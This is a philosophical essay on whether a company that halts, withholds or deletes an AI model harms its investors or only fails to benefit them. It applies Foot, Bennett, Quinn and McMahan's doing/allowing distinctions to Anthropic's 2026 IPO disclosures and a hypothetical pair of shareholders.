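# Does pausing or abandoning an AI project harm investors, or only fail to benefit them?

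## What investors stand to lose when an AI project stops

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on computing capacity, training and testing before they can sell access to a model, and they pay for much of this with investors' money. If a company comes to think a project is too dangerous to continue, it can pause the work, withhold a finished model, withdraw one that customers already use, or abandon the project. This section calls any of these decisions a "halt". In 2026, for example, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

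A simple argument for stopping an AI project that endangers the public is that continuing does harm, while stopping only denies investors a gain. Doing harm is much harder to justify than failing to provide a gain, so the company needs a far better reason to continue than to stop. The danger can be very large. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

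The objection to this argument is that stopping is also a decision, and it costs someone money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has given customers a delivery date and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more tests, the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter, and somebody has to approve missing the target. When the share price then falls, a person who bought at the higher price may well feel that the company has taken something from her. If she is right, the company harms somebody whether it stops or continues, and the simple argument fails as stated.

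### Doing harm, allowing harm and failing to benefit

The argument relies on the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it (Woollard 2024, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*). Doing harm means causing it through one's own agency, as when a driver runs into a cyclist. Allowing harm means not preventing harm that comes from elsewhere, as when someone notices a leaking tap and lets the water run. Failing to benefit a person means not giving them a gain one could have given, as when a man does not offer his neighbour a spare concert ticket. The leak leaves the owner of the house worse off than before, whereas the neighbour is no worse off without the ticket.

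A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, such as the duty not to rob a passer-by, while a positive duty is a duty to help, such as the duty to look after one's aged parents. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, took the contrast from the jurist Salmond, who described a positive right as a right to receive a benefit and a negative right as merely a right not to be harmed. She also extended "positive duty" to include acts of charity, some of which nobody strictly owes. This broader sense is useful here because providing the profit an investor hopes for might be strictly owed, purely charitable, or something in between.

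Foot argues that negative duties generally outweigh positive ones. She says there is something wrong with most people in rich countries because they let others starve abroad, but that it would be nonsense to pretend this is morally the same as sending poisoned food. Even the strictest positive duty does not weigh as much as a negative one, since a parent may not commit murder to feed his starving children. By the same reasoning, even if a company owed its investors its best efforts to make money, that duty alone would not justify injuring the public to make it.

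Two of Foot's cases show why the classification matters. The driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto a track with five men on it or a track with one. He will injure somebody either way, so two negative duties conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. A judge can stop a riot that will kill several people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. He must choose between inflicting an injury and failing to bring aid, and Foot holds that we can't infer what he should do from what the driver should do. If a halt merely fails to benefit investors, a company that presses on is injuring some people to benefit others, so its position is close to the judge's. If a halt harms investors, the company is closer to the driver and has to compare the injuries. That comparison might still heavily favour stopping, since a fall in a share price is much less serious than a death.

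The doctrine concerns what it takes to justify conduct, not how bad unjustified conduct is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an illustration from Quinn, whose *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defends the doctrine on the basis of rights. The police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So a company that halted a project carelessly, or for a bad reason, could not excuse itself by saying it had only allowed a loss.

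Some philosophers reject the doctrine. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan has objected that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can make a large difference in another. Anyone who agrees with Rachels will think the argument for halting fails regardless of how halting affects investors, and will instead compare what each side stands to lose.

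For everyone else, two questions remain that people easily confuse. The first is whether the halt harms the investor at all. The second is whether the company does that harm or only allows it. Answering one does not answer the other. A storm that sinks a ship harms the owner of the cargo, although no one did the harm. An employer who decides against a Christmas bonus has made a decision, but whether the staff are worse off depends on the baseline, meaning the situation theirs is compared with. They are paid as much as last month but a good deal less than they were counting on for December.

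The answer to neither question depends on whether the company wanted the loss or was right to cause it. A driver who steers into one person to avoid hitting several has killed that person without wishing to, and killing in self-defence is still killing. So a board that regrets its shareholders' losses may still have harmed them, and may have been right to do so. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it either. In the *Encyclopedia*'s example, a poisoner gives her victim small doses that have a 20% chance of failing. If he dies, she has killed him. Uncertainty also matters when considering the public, because a dangerous release may injure no one. Until it does, the company has exposed people to a risk but has not yet harmed them.

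How a halt affects an investor may also depend on what the company promised. An employer who withholds wages that a worker has already earned leaves her bank balance unchanged but still wrongs her, because she has a claim to the money, which philosophers and lawyers call an entitlement. Companies promise different investors very different things, so the effect of a halt may differ from one investor to another.

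### The investors and what the company promised them

Anthropic has investors of every relevant kind, and it had to disclose their terms when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Shareholders hold a residual claim, a right to a share of whatever remains after the company has paid its fixed debts, and no one promises them a return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, gives each ordinary Class A share one vote. It also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but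 has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders together control 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. A buyer of Class A stock therefore cannot force the company to continue or drop a project.

Lenders have firmer terms than shareholders. Bondholders lend a fixed sum at fixed interest and are repaid before shareholders, so a halt harms them mainly if it makes repayment less likely. That is a real possibility, since Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares, so its value follows the share price while the company does well. If the company struggles, the holder is still owed the loan, though that may be far less than the shares would have fetched. Amazon has $6.2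 billion of these notes outstanding, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

Employees who take part of their pay in shares have the same residual claim as any other shareholder, but they gave work for it and may have accepted a smaller salary in exchange. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* predicted that the listing would make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Most of that wealth stayed on paper at first because the terms of the listing barred most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A halt during those months would have caught employees who could not yet sell most of their shares, though the company had promised them only the shares and not a particular price.

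The cloud providers are the hardest investors to classify because they are also suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes Anthropic describing the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". After the listing, Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no promise of a return, but their supply contracts promise them very large payments. Hindustan Times reports that even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing capacity, it has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion. If its spending with Amazon falls short, it has to pay the difference. A halt could therefore cut the value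 of Amazon's stake in Anthropic by billions without changing Amazon's right to payment.

### Six forms of halt

What investors stand to lose depends on the stage at which a company halts a project. The earliest way to halt one is not to start the next training run. The company loses nothing it already has, but it gives up the model that the run would have produced and any revenue from it. Anthropic says that new models drive its customers' usage and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

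When a company stops a training run partway through, it also loses the money it has already spent on that run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sudden stop could leave it paying for computers it isn't using.

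Withholding a finished model comes later still, after the company has paid the full cost of making it but before it has made any sales. Anthropic said in its filing that its safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use, as Sharma notes. Withdrawing a model already in use cuts off income the company is receiving and disrupts customers who have built on the model. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors of a possible "need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

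A company can also delete a model or scrap the equipment that runs it. This destroys something the company owned and in which its shareholders had an indirect stake. The company could still sell a withheld model later if more work solved the safety problem, but it would have to pay to train a deleted model again before selling it.

Finally, a company that stops a project may break a contract with a customer, lender or supplier, though some contracts allow early termination. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which draws on a September draft of the prospectus, describes an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion that Anthropic could largely cancel on 90 days' notice. Under the same draft, Anthropic could exit its Microsoft agreement only if Microsoft committed a serious breach and failed to fix it. Anthropic could therefore give notice to xAI without breaking their contract,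 but walking away from Microsoft would be a breach, and any compensation would reduce what is left for shareholders.

One decision can combine several of these forms, as when a company withdraws a model that it had contracted to supply. Most of them can be temporary. Bills continue during a pause, and Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months. It could have covered those commitments from these reserves, but spending money on idle machines would leave less for shareholders.

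### Ada and Ben

Investors in the same company rarely pay the same price for their shares, so one can be ahead while another is behind. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in its offering, opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the close, a buyer in the offering was up $14.17 a share, while a buyer at the opening was down $14.33.

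Suppose Ada and Ben each own one share in an AI company. Ada bought hers at $100, and Ben bought his at today's price of $300. The company is deciding whether to continue its one large project, or to pause or abandon it for the sake of public safety. The value of a share depends on the decision as follows.

| The company's decision | Value of one share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Go on with the project | 60% chance of $500, 40% chance of $0 |
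| Pause it | $240 |
| Abandon it | $40 |

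## Whether stopping counts as an action or an inaction: Foot, Bennett and Quinn

If the company abandons its project, Ben's share falls from $300 to $40. Suppose for now that this loss harms him. The company then either does the harm or only allows it. Foot, Bennett and Quinn each give an account of this distinction, and none of them simply equates doing harm with moving and allowing harm with keeping still. So it isn't enough to note that an engineer who types a command to end a training run has plainly acted, while a board that never approves the next run has not. The three accounts imply the same answer for some halts but different answers for others.

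### Starting a harmful sequence and letting one run

The case of a hospital respirator shows the problem with the obvious test. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot finds switching off a respirator morally indistinguishable from letting the patient die, though people might call it killing. She adds that a respirator which someone had to turn on again every morning would raise the same moral problems as an ordinary one. A doctor could end treatment on that machine by doing nothing, but would have to press a switch on an ordinary one. If the moral problems are the same, pressing the switch can't be what matters.

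Foot asks instead where the harm came from. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, such as a poisoning, and we can usually say who began it. Someone who puts poison in a drink is the agent of the death that follows, but someone who fails to save a person from an accident or a disease ordinarily is not. Sometimes nobody can pick out a single sequence, as in Foot's example of a traveller in the desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine.

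Foot's main evidence is a pair of rescues. In Rescue I, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the tide when they hear of one more person in danger elsewhere. They can't save everyone, so they leave him to die. In Rescue II, the one person is stuck on the narrow road ahead. He is otherwise safe, but the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Both cases involve a choice between one death and five, yet Foot thinks the rescuers may drive on in Rescue I and must stop in Rescue II, because they may let a fatal sequence of events run its course but may not start one. Not everyone shares her judgement of Rescue II, and the difference in how people judge the two cases may partly reflect how they weigh losses against missed gains.

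In this sense, a person can allow harm either by failing to stop a sequence that is already under way or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. Removing an obstacle takes an action, but Foot still counts it as allowing because the harm comes from elsewhere. As Woollard (2008) explains in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Foot later added that a person does harm not only by starting a sequence but also by keeping one going when it would otherwise have stopped. In a related example of Woollard's, a rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork and might go either way, until Jones reaches in and pushes it down the branch where a man is trapped. Jones kills the man even though he did not set the rock rolling.

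Foot explains why this matters morally by contrasting negative and positive duties, which she now pairs with rights against interference and rights to goods or services. She says that we may not deprive a person of his property but do not have to help him secure his hold on it, which bears directly on Ada and Ben.

To apply Foot's account to a halt, we have to identify the sequence of events that ends in Ben's loss. A plausible sequence begins well before the decision to stop. The company has to pay wages and computing bills, its rivals are trying to win its customers, and its older models will earn less as better ones appear. These events would reduce the value of a share if nobody countered them, and the company's work on the project has been countering them. When the company stops working, it lets them continue, so it allows the loss. If it doesn't start the next run, it fails to prevent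 the loss, and if it shuts down a run in progress, it removes an obstacle to the loss. A training run that engineers had to restart every morning would be equivalent to Foot's imagined respirator.

The company certainly starts a different sequence that a critic could point to, in which it announces the halt, shareholders sell and the price falls. But the share would be worth less even without the announcement. If the company halted in secret, Ben could sell for $300 to a buyer who didn't know, but the company would have no more income to share out than if it had told everyone.

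Quinn raised a deeper problem by imagining a man who has always refuelled his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out, though he has never promised to. One day, five equally close and needy friends who live far away need him at once, so he leaves and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has surely only allowed this death. Yet before the emergency the neighbour was not freezing, nor in any ordinary sense in danger, so it is hard to find a sequence already under way that the man allowed to continue. Quinn suggests that if there was a danger, it consisted partly in what the man might fail to do.

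Samuel Rickless replied in 1997 that common sense does not support Quinn here. Woollard, who reports the criticism, explains that the worsening weather, the neighbour's vulnerability to cold and his inability to light the furnace together threatened his life, and that the helper had been staving off the threat. She agrees with Rickless about the case but thinks it too quick to dismiss Quinn on that ground. Foot's defenders still have to explain why the missed visit isn't itself part of what killed the neighbour. They could stipulate that whenever harm seems to come from a failure to help, the harm really continues some earlier sequence. But then, as Quinn pointed out, they would be relying on the idea of inaction, which Foot had meant to avoid.

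Ben's position is much like the neighbour's. He was not losing money before the halt, and if his investment was at risk, part of the risk was that the company might stop. A defender of Rickless will say that bills and rivals threatened Ben all along, while a defender of Quinn can reach the same verdict more directly by saying that the company has stopped helping him. The disagreement matters more when the company stops by taking some action, because then a failure to help may not explain the loss.

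### Counting the ways a person could have moved

In *Negation and Abstention*, Jonathan Bennett looks for the distinction in the range of things a person could have done. He compares two stories about a vehicle on a slope that ends in a cliff. In Push, someone pushes a stationary vehicle, and it rolls over the edge. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and someone who could put a rock in its path does not. Bennett takes it as uncontroversial that the person in Push makes the vehicle fall and the person in Stayback lets it fall.

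Bennett starts with the least informative fact about the person's behaviour that, added to the facts about his surroundings, fully explains the crash. In Stayback, that fact is that he did not put the rock in the way. His turning and walking off would also explain the crash, but it is more specific than necessary. In Push, facts about what he refrained from doing are not enough, and the explanation has to include his pushing the vehicle hard enough to start it moving. Bennett calls the fact in Push positive and the fact in Stayback negative. A fact is negative if it would hold for nearly all the ways the person could have moved at that moment, including keeping still. So if nearly all of those ways would have led to the same result, he only allowed it.

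Bennett needs a way to measure "most", because there are infinitely many ways of walking north and infinitely many ways of not walking north. He gives two descriptions of a movement equal shares of the possibilities if they are equally specific. He supposes that a few dozen kinds of movement, such as a certain push or kick, would get the rock into place. Each has an equally specific near miss, such as a similar kick that passes to one side of the rock, and countless other movements don't look like an attempt to move the rock at all. The movements that would save the vehicle are therefore a tiny share of the possibilities.

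Developing a model is like saving the vehicle in that very few of the ways people could behave would achieve it. To start a training run, an engineer has to type particular commands on a particular system, and almost anything else she could type or do that afternoon would not start it. Releasing a finished model also takes precise steps by several people. If the staff had behaved in almost any other way, there would have been no new model to sell. Under Bennett's test, most halts therefore count as negative, which means that the company allows its investors' loss.

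The answer changes if a run can continue on its own, because almost anything the staff might do, including going home, leaves it running, and only a few movements will end it. An engineer who presses the key that stops the run is like the person who pushes the vehicle. The answer also depends on whose movements one counts and over what period, since Bennett framed his test for one person at one moment. A run might need no attention for an hour but a good deal over three months, and measured over the three months, stopping it is negative again.

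Quinn attacked the test with two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In the first, dust is floating in a room, and if Henry keeps completely still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would save Bill, so by Bennett's test Henry does the harm by keeping still. In the second, any movement will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion, and the test implies that if Henry waves an arm, he merely allows Bill's death. Both results seem backwards. Quinn adds that Henry may keep still in the dusty room if he must do so to save five other people, but may not set off the detector to save five.

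Bennett answers that we misjudge such cases because keeping still is rarely the only way to bring something about. If Henry had to sweat and strain to stay motionless because he wanted the explosion, his stillness would feel like doing. The *Encyclopedia* also reports Bennett's example of a person who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates. He surely does harm by keeping still. These examples make Bennett's verdict about the dust easier to accept, but they help less with the motion detector, because it is still very hard to believe that Henry merely lets Bill die by waving at it.

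Frances Howard-Snyder found another difficulty with Bennett's test. An assassin named Sassan shoots his victim while a second assassin stands by to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could do would leave the victim dead, so the test implies that he only allows the death. Similarly, if a company deleted a model while a regulator stood ready to delete it if the company didn't, the test would imply that the company merely allowed the loss, even though it plainly caused it.

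A board could not rely much on Bennett's classification even if the test had no counterexamples. According to the *Encyclopedia*, he thinks that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that there is no moral difference when the two are equally hard to avoid and everything else is equal. On his view, then, a board defending a halt would have to appeal to how hard it would have been to continue, rather than to the fact that most of the ways it could have behaved would have had the same result.

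### The most direct contribution to a harm

Quinn goes back to the distinction between action and inaction, but applies it to whichever of the things a person did or failed to do most directly explains the harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. In Rescue I, the party's driving off to save the five explains the one man's death only by explaining why nobody saved him, so the party's most direct contribution is its failure to save him. In Rescue II, its most direct contribution is driving over him.

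In Quinn's terms, a person's agency is positive when an action, either his own or an object's, most directly explains the harm, and negative when his failure to prevent the harm most directly explains it. Quinn included objects because of two further rescue cases, both set on a train.

In one of Quinn's cases, rescuers are on a train to reach five people who will soon die. The train is running on automatic control, so they need do nothing to keep it going, though they could brake. A man is trapped on the track ahead, and they let the train run on. Nobody on board has acted, but Quinn counts their agency as positive because they want the train to go forward, and its going forward kills the man.

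In the other rescue, an explosion has badly hurt five passengers. The rescuers set the train to run forward automatically and hurry back to treat them. They then learn that a man is trapped far ahead, but stopping the train would take time that the passengers don't have. Quinn counts the rescuers' agency as negative because they don't need the train to move and could treat the passengers just as well if its brakes came on by accident.

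The rescuers heading for the five intend the train to keep moving along the track where the man is trapped, though they do not want him to die. This condition about intention is hard to apply. Quinn holds that a bystander who could turn a runaway tram away from five people, but leaves it alone to spare one man on the other track, intends the tram to move towards the five. Yet the bystander would be just as pleased if the tram came off the rails, so by Quinn's reasoning about the explosion, the bystander's agency should be negative.

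A company's intentions are easier to tell when the halt is automated. Suppose a company programs a training run to stop if the model fails a safety test, and the model fails. The staff could override the program, but they want it to stop the run, so on Quinn's view their agency is positive if the program's action most directly explains the investors' loss. Suppose instead that a power-saving program is shutting the machines down while the staff are busy repairing a security fault. They would be glad if the program failed, so their agency is negative. Bennett's test makes their agency negative in both cases, because the program would stop the run almost whatever the staff did. Quinn's answer seems better here, since a company surely can't make itself less responsible for Ben's loss by using a timer instead of an engineer.

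Woollard, in her later survey, identifies a weak point in Quinn's account, which is that he doesn't explain why pushing a boulder is an action and failing to help isn't. She suggests asking whether the fact about the agent would still be true if the agent did not exist. If there were no company, it would still be true that the company had not released a model, but false that it had deleted one. So not releasing a model is an inaction and deleting one is an action. Woollard also notes that Quinn's account handles Sassan easily, since Sassan's most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, regardless of who else was waiting to shoot.

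### The board's vote

On Foot's account, people can act and still only allow a harm, as when a doctor switches off a respirator. So a halt may only allow harm to investors, even though directors vote for it, somebody sends an instruction, and an engineer throws a switch. People can also do harm without acting. Foot gives the example of an actor who fails to turn up, and who spoils the performance rather than letting it be spoiled.

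For Quinn, the vote may be like driving away in Rescue I. It explains the investors' loss by explaining why the staff stopped working on the project, so the staff's not working contributes more directly to the loss. One company's projects might continue until the board votes to end them, while another's lapse unless the board renews them. If the staff at both companies stop work on the same day and for the same reason, it is hard to see why Ben would have a complaint against one board but not the other.

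The vote matters more under Bennett's test, at least if we count only the directors' movements. If projects continue by default, only a few of the ways the directors could move would end one, so voting to end it is positive. Failing to renew a project that would otherwise lapse is negative. We can avoid this odd result by counting the movements of everyone whose work the project needs, but the test doesn't require this.

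### The six forms of halt

The table shows what each account implies about an investor's loss, again assuming that the loss is a harm. In Foot's column, "allowing" includes removing an obstacle.

| Form of halt | Foot | Bennett | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting the next training run | Allowing: the company fails to hold off a loss that bills and rivals would bring | Negative: almost any behaviour leaves the run unstarted | Negative: the most direct contribution is not training the model |
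| Stopping a run partway | Allowing: the company removes its own work, which was holding off the loss | Positive if the run would continue unattended; negative if it needs constant work | Positive if the run would finish unattended; negative if the loss comes from not doing further work |
| Withholding a finished model | Allowing: the company fails to bring in income that would offset its costs | Negative: release takes a series of precise steps | Negative: the most direct contribution is not releasing the model |
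| Withdrawing a model in use | Allowing, if the company is ending a service that it was itself providing | Positive if the service runs unattended; negative if it would soon fail without upkeep | Positive if switching it off ends a service that runs unattended; negative if the company stops maintaining it |
| Deleting a model or scrapping equipment | Doing, as regards the destruction; arguably allowing, as regards later lost sales | Positive: very few movements would destroy it | Positive: the most direct contribution is an action |
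| Breaking a contract by not delivering or paying | Doing, if the company is like the absent actor | Negative: almost any behaviour leaves the contract unperformed | Negative: the most direct contribution is not performing |

On each of these accounts, a company allows its investors' loss when it doesn't start a run or doesn't release a finished model. These are also the cases where it is easiest to argue that stopping a dangerous project is easier to justify than continuing it.

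The accounts disagree about broken contracts. If a company doesn't pay its cloud provider, the provider is rather like an audience whose actor doesn't turn up, which suggests that the company does the harm even though it does nothing. Its shareholders may lose money too, if it has to pay compensation. But Foot also says that a promise can give someone a right to goods or services, so failing to deliver them would breach a positive duty. Her theory doesn't settle which way to treat the missed payment. If the provider's right is a positive one, a serious enough danger to the public may override it quite easily, since she thinks that emergencies quite often override rights based on promises.

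Deletion is the clearest case of doing harm, because the model would have stayed on the company's computers if everyone had left it alone, though even this case isn't wholly clear under Foot's account. In Bennett's third story, Kick, someone kicks away a rock that would have stopped the rolling vehicle. Bennett thinks this person obviously makes the vehicle fall, whereas Woollard reads Foot as saying that he only removes an obstacle. A finished model may be like the rock, if selling it would have kept the company's value from falling. The company could then be said to destroy the model but only allow the later loss of income. Woollard suggests that removing a barrier counts as doing harm when the barrier is in use and isn't made up of the agent's own resources. On that view, the company would need to know whether the model morally belonged to it or to its shareholders.

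Even if deletion harms investors, it may be justified. Foot accepts that exceptional circumstances can override a right against interference, and cites Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. She is stricter when lives are at stake on both sides, and says we may not start a flood to stop a fire even if the fire would kill more people. Ben stands to lose only money, so a company that deletes a dangerous model is more like the person who destroys the house than the person who starts the flood.

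The hardest case is pressing a key that ends a run. If the run needed weeks of further work, pressing the key would explain Ben's loss only by explaining why the staff didn't do that work, and Quinn could treat it like driving away in Rescue I. If the run would have finished unattended, the company had nothing left to do, so no failure to act explains the loss more directly than pressing the key does. The company's agency is then positive by Quinn's definition, while Foot can still compare the key to the switch on a respirator. Quinn thought his account might need "special amendments" for cases where someone actively withdraws aid, but, as Woollard notes, he never explained them. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, offers a criterion for such cases that depends on whether the aid was already complete and self-sustaining or still needed more from the person who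 gave it.

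## Withdrawing help that is still under way

If a doctor switches off the respirator keeping a patient alive because he has asked her to, most people would say that she lets him die of his illness. If an intruder who wants the patient dead switches it off, he kills him. Foot's account doesn't easily separate the two cases, because she counts removing an obstacle to harm as allowing the harm. An engineer who ends a training run also removes something that was holding off a loss, so we need to know whether she is more like the doctor or the intruder.

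McMahan's 1993 article is about cases like these. He limited it to the removal of aid that keeps someone alive, although he expected the analysis to help with other cases of killing and letting die. Applying the analysis to money goes further than he did. But Ben is like the patient in one important way, since what he has depends on work that other people can stop.

### Who gives the help, and what it still needs

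McMahan first considers who provided the aid. In a later book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he describes a swimmer who tries to pull a drowning man to shore. The man panics and claws at him, and to save himself the swimmer has to push him off and swim away. The push leads directly to the man's death, but if the swimmer had never tried to help, he would only have let the man drown. McMahan thinks it absurd that the attempt could make him a killer. Someone who withdraws help he is giving only stops saving the other person.

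Withdrawing help is different if somebody else provided it. In a case from the article that Lange recounts in *On Fetal Rights*, a woman jumps from a burning building towards a net. A man who knows she needs the net, but did not put it there, takes it away, and she dies when she hits the ground. He kills her, even though he never touches her and had nothing to do with the fire, because the help he withdrew was not his own. The intruder at the hospital also kills, because somebody else was providing the treatment, whereas the doctor who stops was the one treating the patient.

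*Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) quotes McMahan's story of a little Dutch boy who sees a dike beginning to crack and puts his finger in the hole. Nobody comes for hours, and eventually he gets bored and hungry and leaves. The dike bursts and the flood kills many people. The boy has surely not flooded the town, even though pulling out his finger was an act and boredom was a poor reason for it. The story also shows that a person can help just by staying where they are.

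Whether withdrawing help does harm depends on more than who provided it. In McMahan's pipe sealer case, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any toxic chemicals escape. Years later he removes the seal, and the chemicals get into the water supply and kill someone. Although he provided the seal, he kills the victim by removing it, because it was working without any further help from him. McMahan calls such help self-sustaining and says it has become a fixed part of the background. He compares the worker to a rescuer who brings a drowning man ashore and then carries him back out to sea.

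Help can also fail to be self-sustaining because it hasn't started to work. In one of two cases that McMahan borrowed from Kagan, a man posts a cheque that would save somebody's life, then intercepts it and tears it up. In the other, he gives the cheque to someone else to post and then tells her not to. Lange points out that the recipient would have lived if the man had done nothing more, so it isn't obvious that the help still needed anything from him. McMahan nevertheless holds that the man lets the recipient die, since the money had not yet done any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Bennett, in which a benefactor also stops the money before it arrives, by ringing his attorney to cancel a direct debit that would have fed a starving child.

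Under McMahan's criteria, someone who removes help merely allows the harm if he provided the help himself and it either still needs something from him or has not yet begun to work. He does the harm if somebody else provided the help, or if he provided it himself but it is now complete and would go on working without him.

McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* adds two qualifications that matter for companies, the first of which is about people who act for the provider. Judith Thomson imagined a woman who wakes up in hospital to find a sick violinist using her kidneys. If she can't reach the switch that would disconnect him, she may ask a doctor to press it. The doctor was not keeping the violinist alive, but McMahan thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the doctor kills the violinist when the woman would only have let him die, because the doctor acts as her agent. McMahan makes the same allowance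 for a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient and ends a treatment that the colleague began, because both act as the physician in charge.

An engineer who ends a run on the board's instructions therefore counts as acting for the company, and a new board can end what an old one started without becoming an intruder. An employee who shuts the run down against instructions doesn't count as acting for the company. Bronner similarly says that a doctor who withdraws treatment without consent may become an intruder on the rest of the medical team's work.

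The other qualification concerns responsibility for the danger. If a man knocks someone into deep water and doesn't pull him out, his failure to help only lets the victim drown, but it makes the earlier knock a killing. Similarly, a company might sell new shares while hiding a plan to abandon the project that gave them their value. Stopping work later would only withdraw help, but it would make the earlier sale an act that harmed the buyers. A company that warned buyers it might halt would be in a better position, although they could still lose just as much.

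### Runs that need no attention

Quinn found ending an unattended run the hardest halt to classify. On McMahan's criteria, a run that would finish without the staff looks rather like the sealed pipe. But McMahan doesn't think help is self-sustaining merely because nobody has to do anything. If it continually uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider", such as his body, money or machines, then he is still giving it. For example, the boy with his finger in the dike is still giving help, even though he only has to stand still.

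An unattended run continuously uses computers and electricity that the company could use for something else. So the engineer who stops it is withdrawing help in progress, and the company allows the loss. McMahan was less sure about this part of his account than about the rest. Bronner reports that McMahan was ambivalent in his article about whether a doctor who turns off life support is like someone who takes a hand from under a swimmer's head or like a lifeguard who throws a rescued swimmer back. The same doubt could arise about stopping an unattended run.

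The account is more helpful with Quinn's case of the neighbour's unfuelled furnace, because McMahan holds that a threat can also be latent in a person's dependence on others. Parents who go on holiday and leave their baby unfed start no fatal sequence, and nothing was threatening the baby while they fed it. Their conduct must count as either killing the baby or letting it die, and McMahan says they let it die. If he is right, we needn't decide whether bills and rivals were threatening Ben all along. It is enough that his share would keep its value only if the company kept working.

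Woollard treats the neighbour case differently, arguing that the sequence must be independent of the agent's behaviour in the right way but need not have begun before his choice. A rescuer who drives past a trapped man lets him die whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll hours later. But she accepts that Foot's defenders still have to explain what kind of independence is required, since a harm that someone allows always depends in some way on what he does.

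Parents who let their baby starve behave at least as badly as many people who kill. McMahan attributes this to their relationship with the child, which makes letting it die much worse. A company's relationship with its investors could likewise make it worse for the company to let them lose money.

### Does the person who withdraws help cause the harm?

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) agree with McMahan about the starving baby but not about the respirator. They hold that we let something happen only if it would also have happened had we made no decision about it. The mother lets her baby die, because it would have died even if she had been unconscious. But a doctor who switches off a patient's respirator causes his death, even if she owns the machine, because he would have lived if she had been unconscious. Persson and Savulescu prefer to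 say that the disease kills him, but that the doctor causes it to do so.

They support this by comparing two ways of dying in a blizzard. Someone who sits in a shelter and stops putting wood on the fire lets himself die of cold, while someone who walks out into the snow causes his own death, even though he too gives up warmth he was providing for himself. A defender of McMahan could answer that the walker leaves his protection behind instead of ending it, so he is an odd comparison for a doctor who turns off a machine.

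On Persson and Savulescu's test, a company lets its investors lose money if it doesn't start a training run, but causes the loss if it stops one that would have continued unattended. A board also causes the loss if it votes to end a project that staff would otherwise have continued. Persson and Savulescu's view implies that this doesn't in itself make the decision harder to justify, because they deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die. They also think it absurd that someone who could permissibly have withheld aid might be forbidden to withdraw it.

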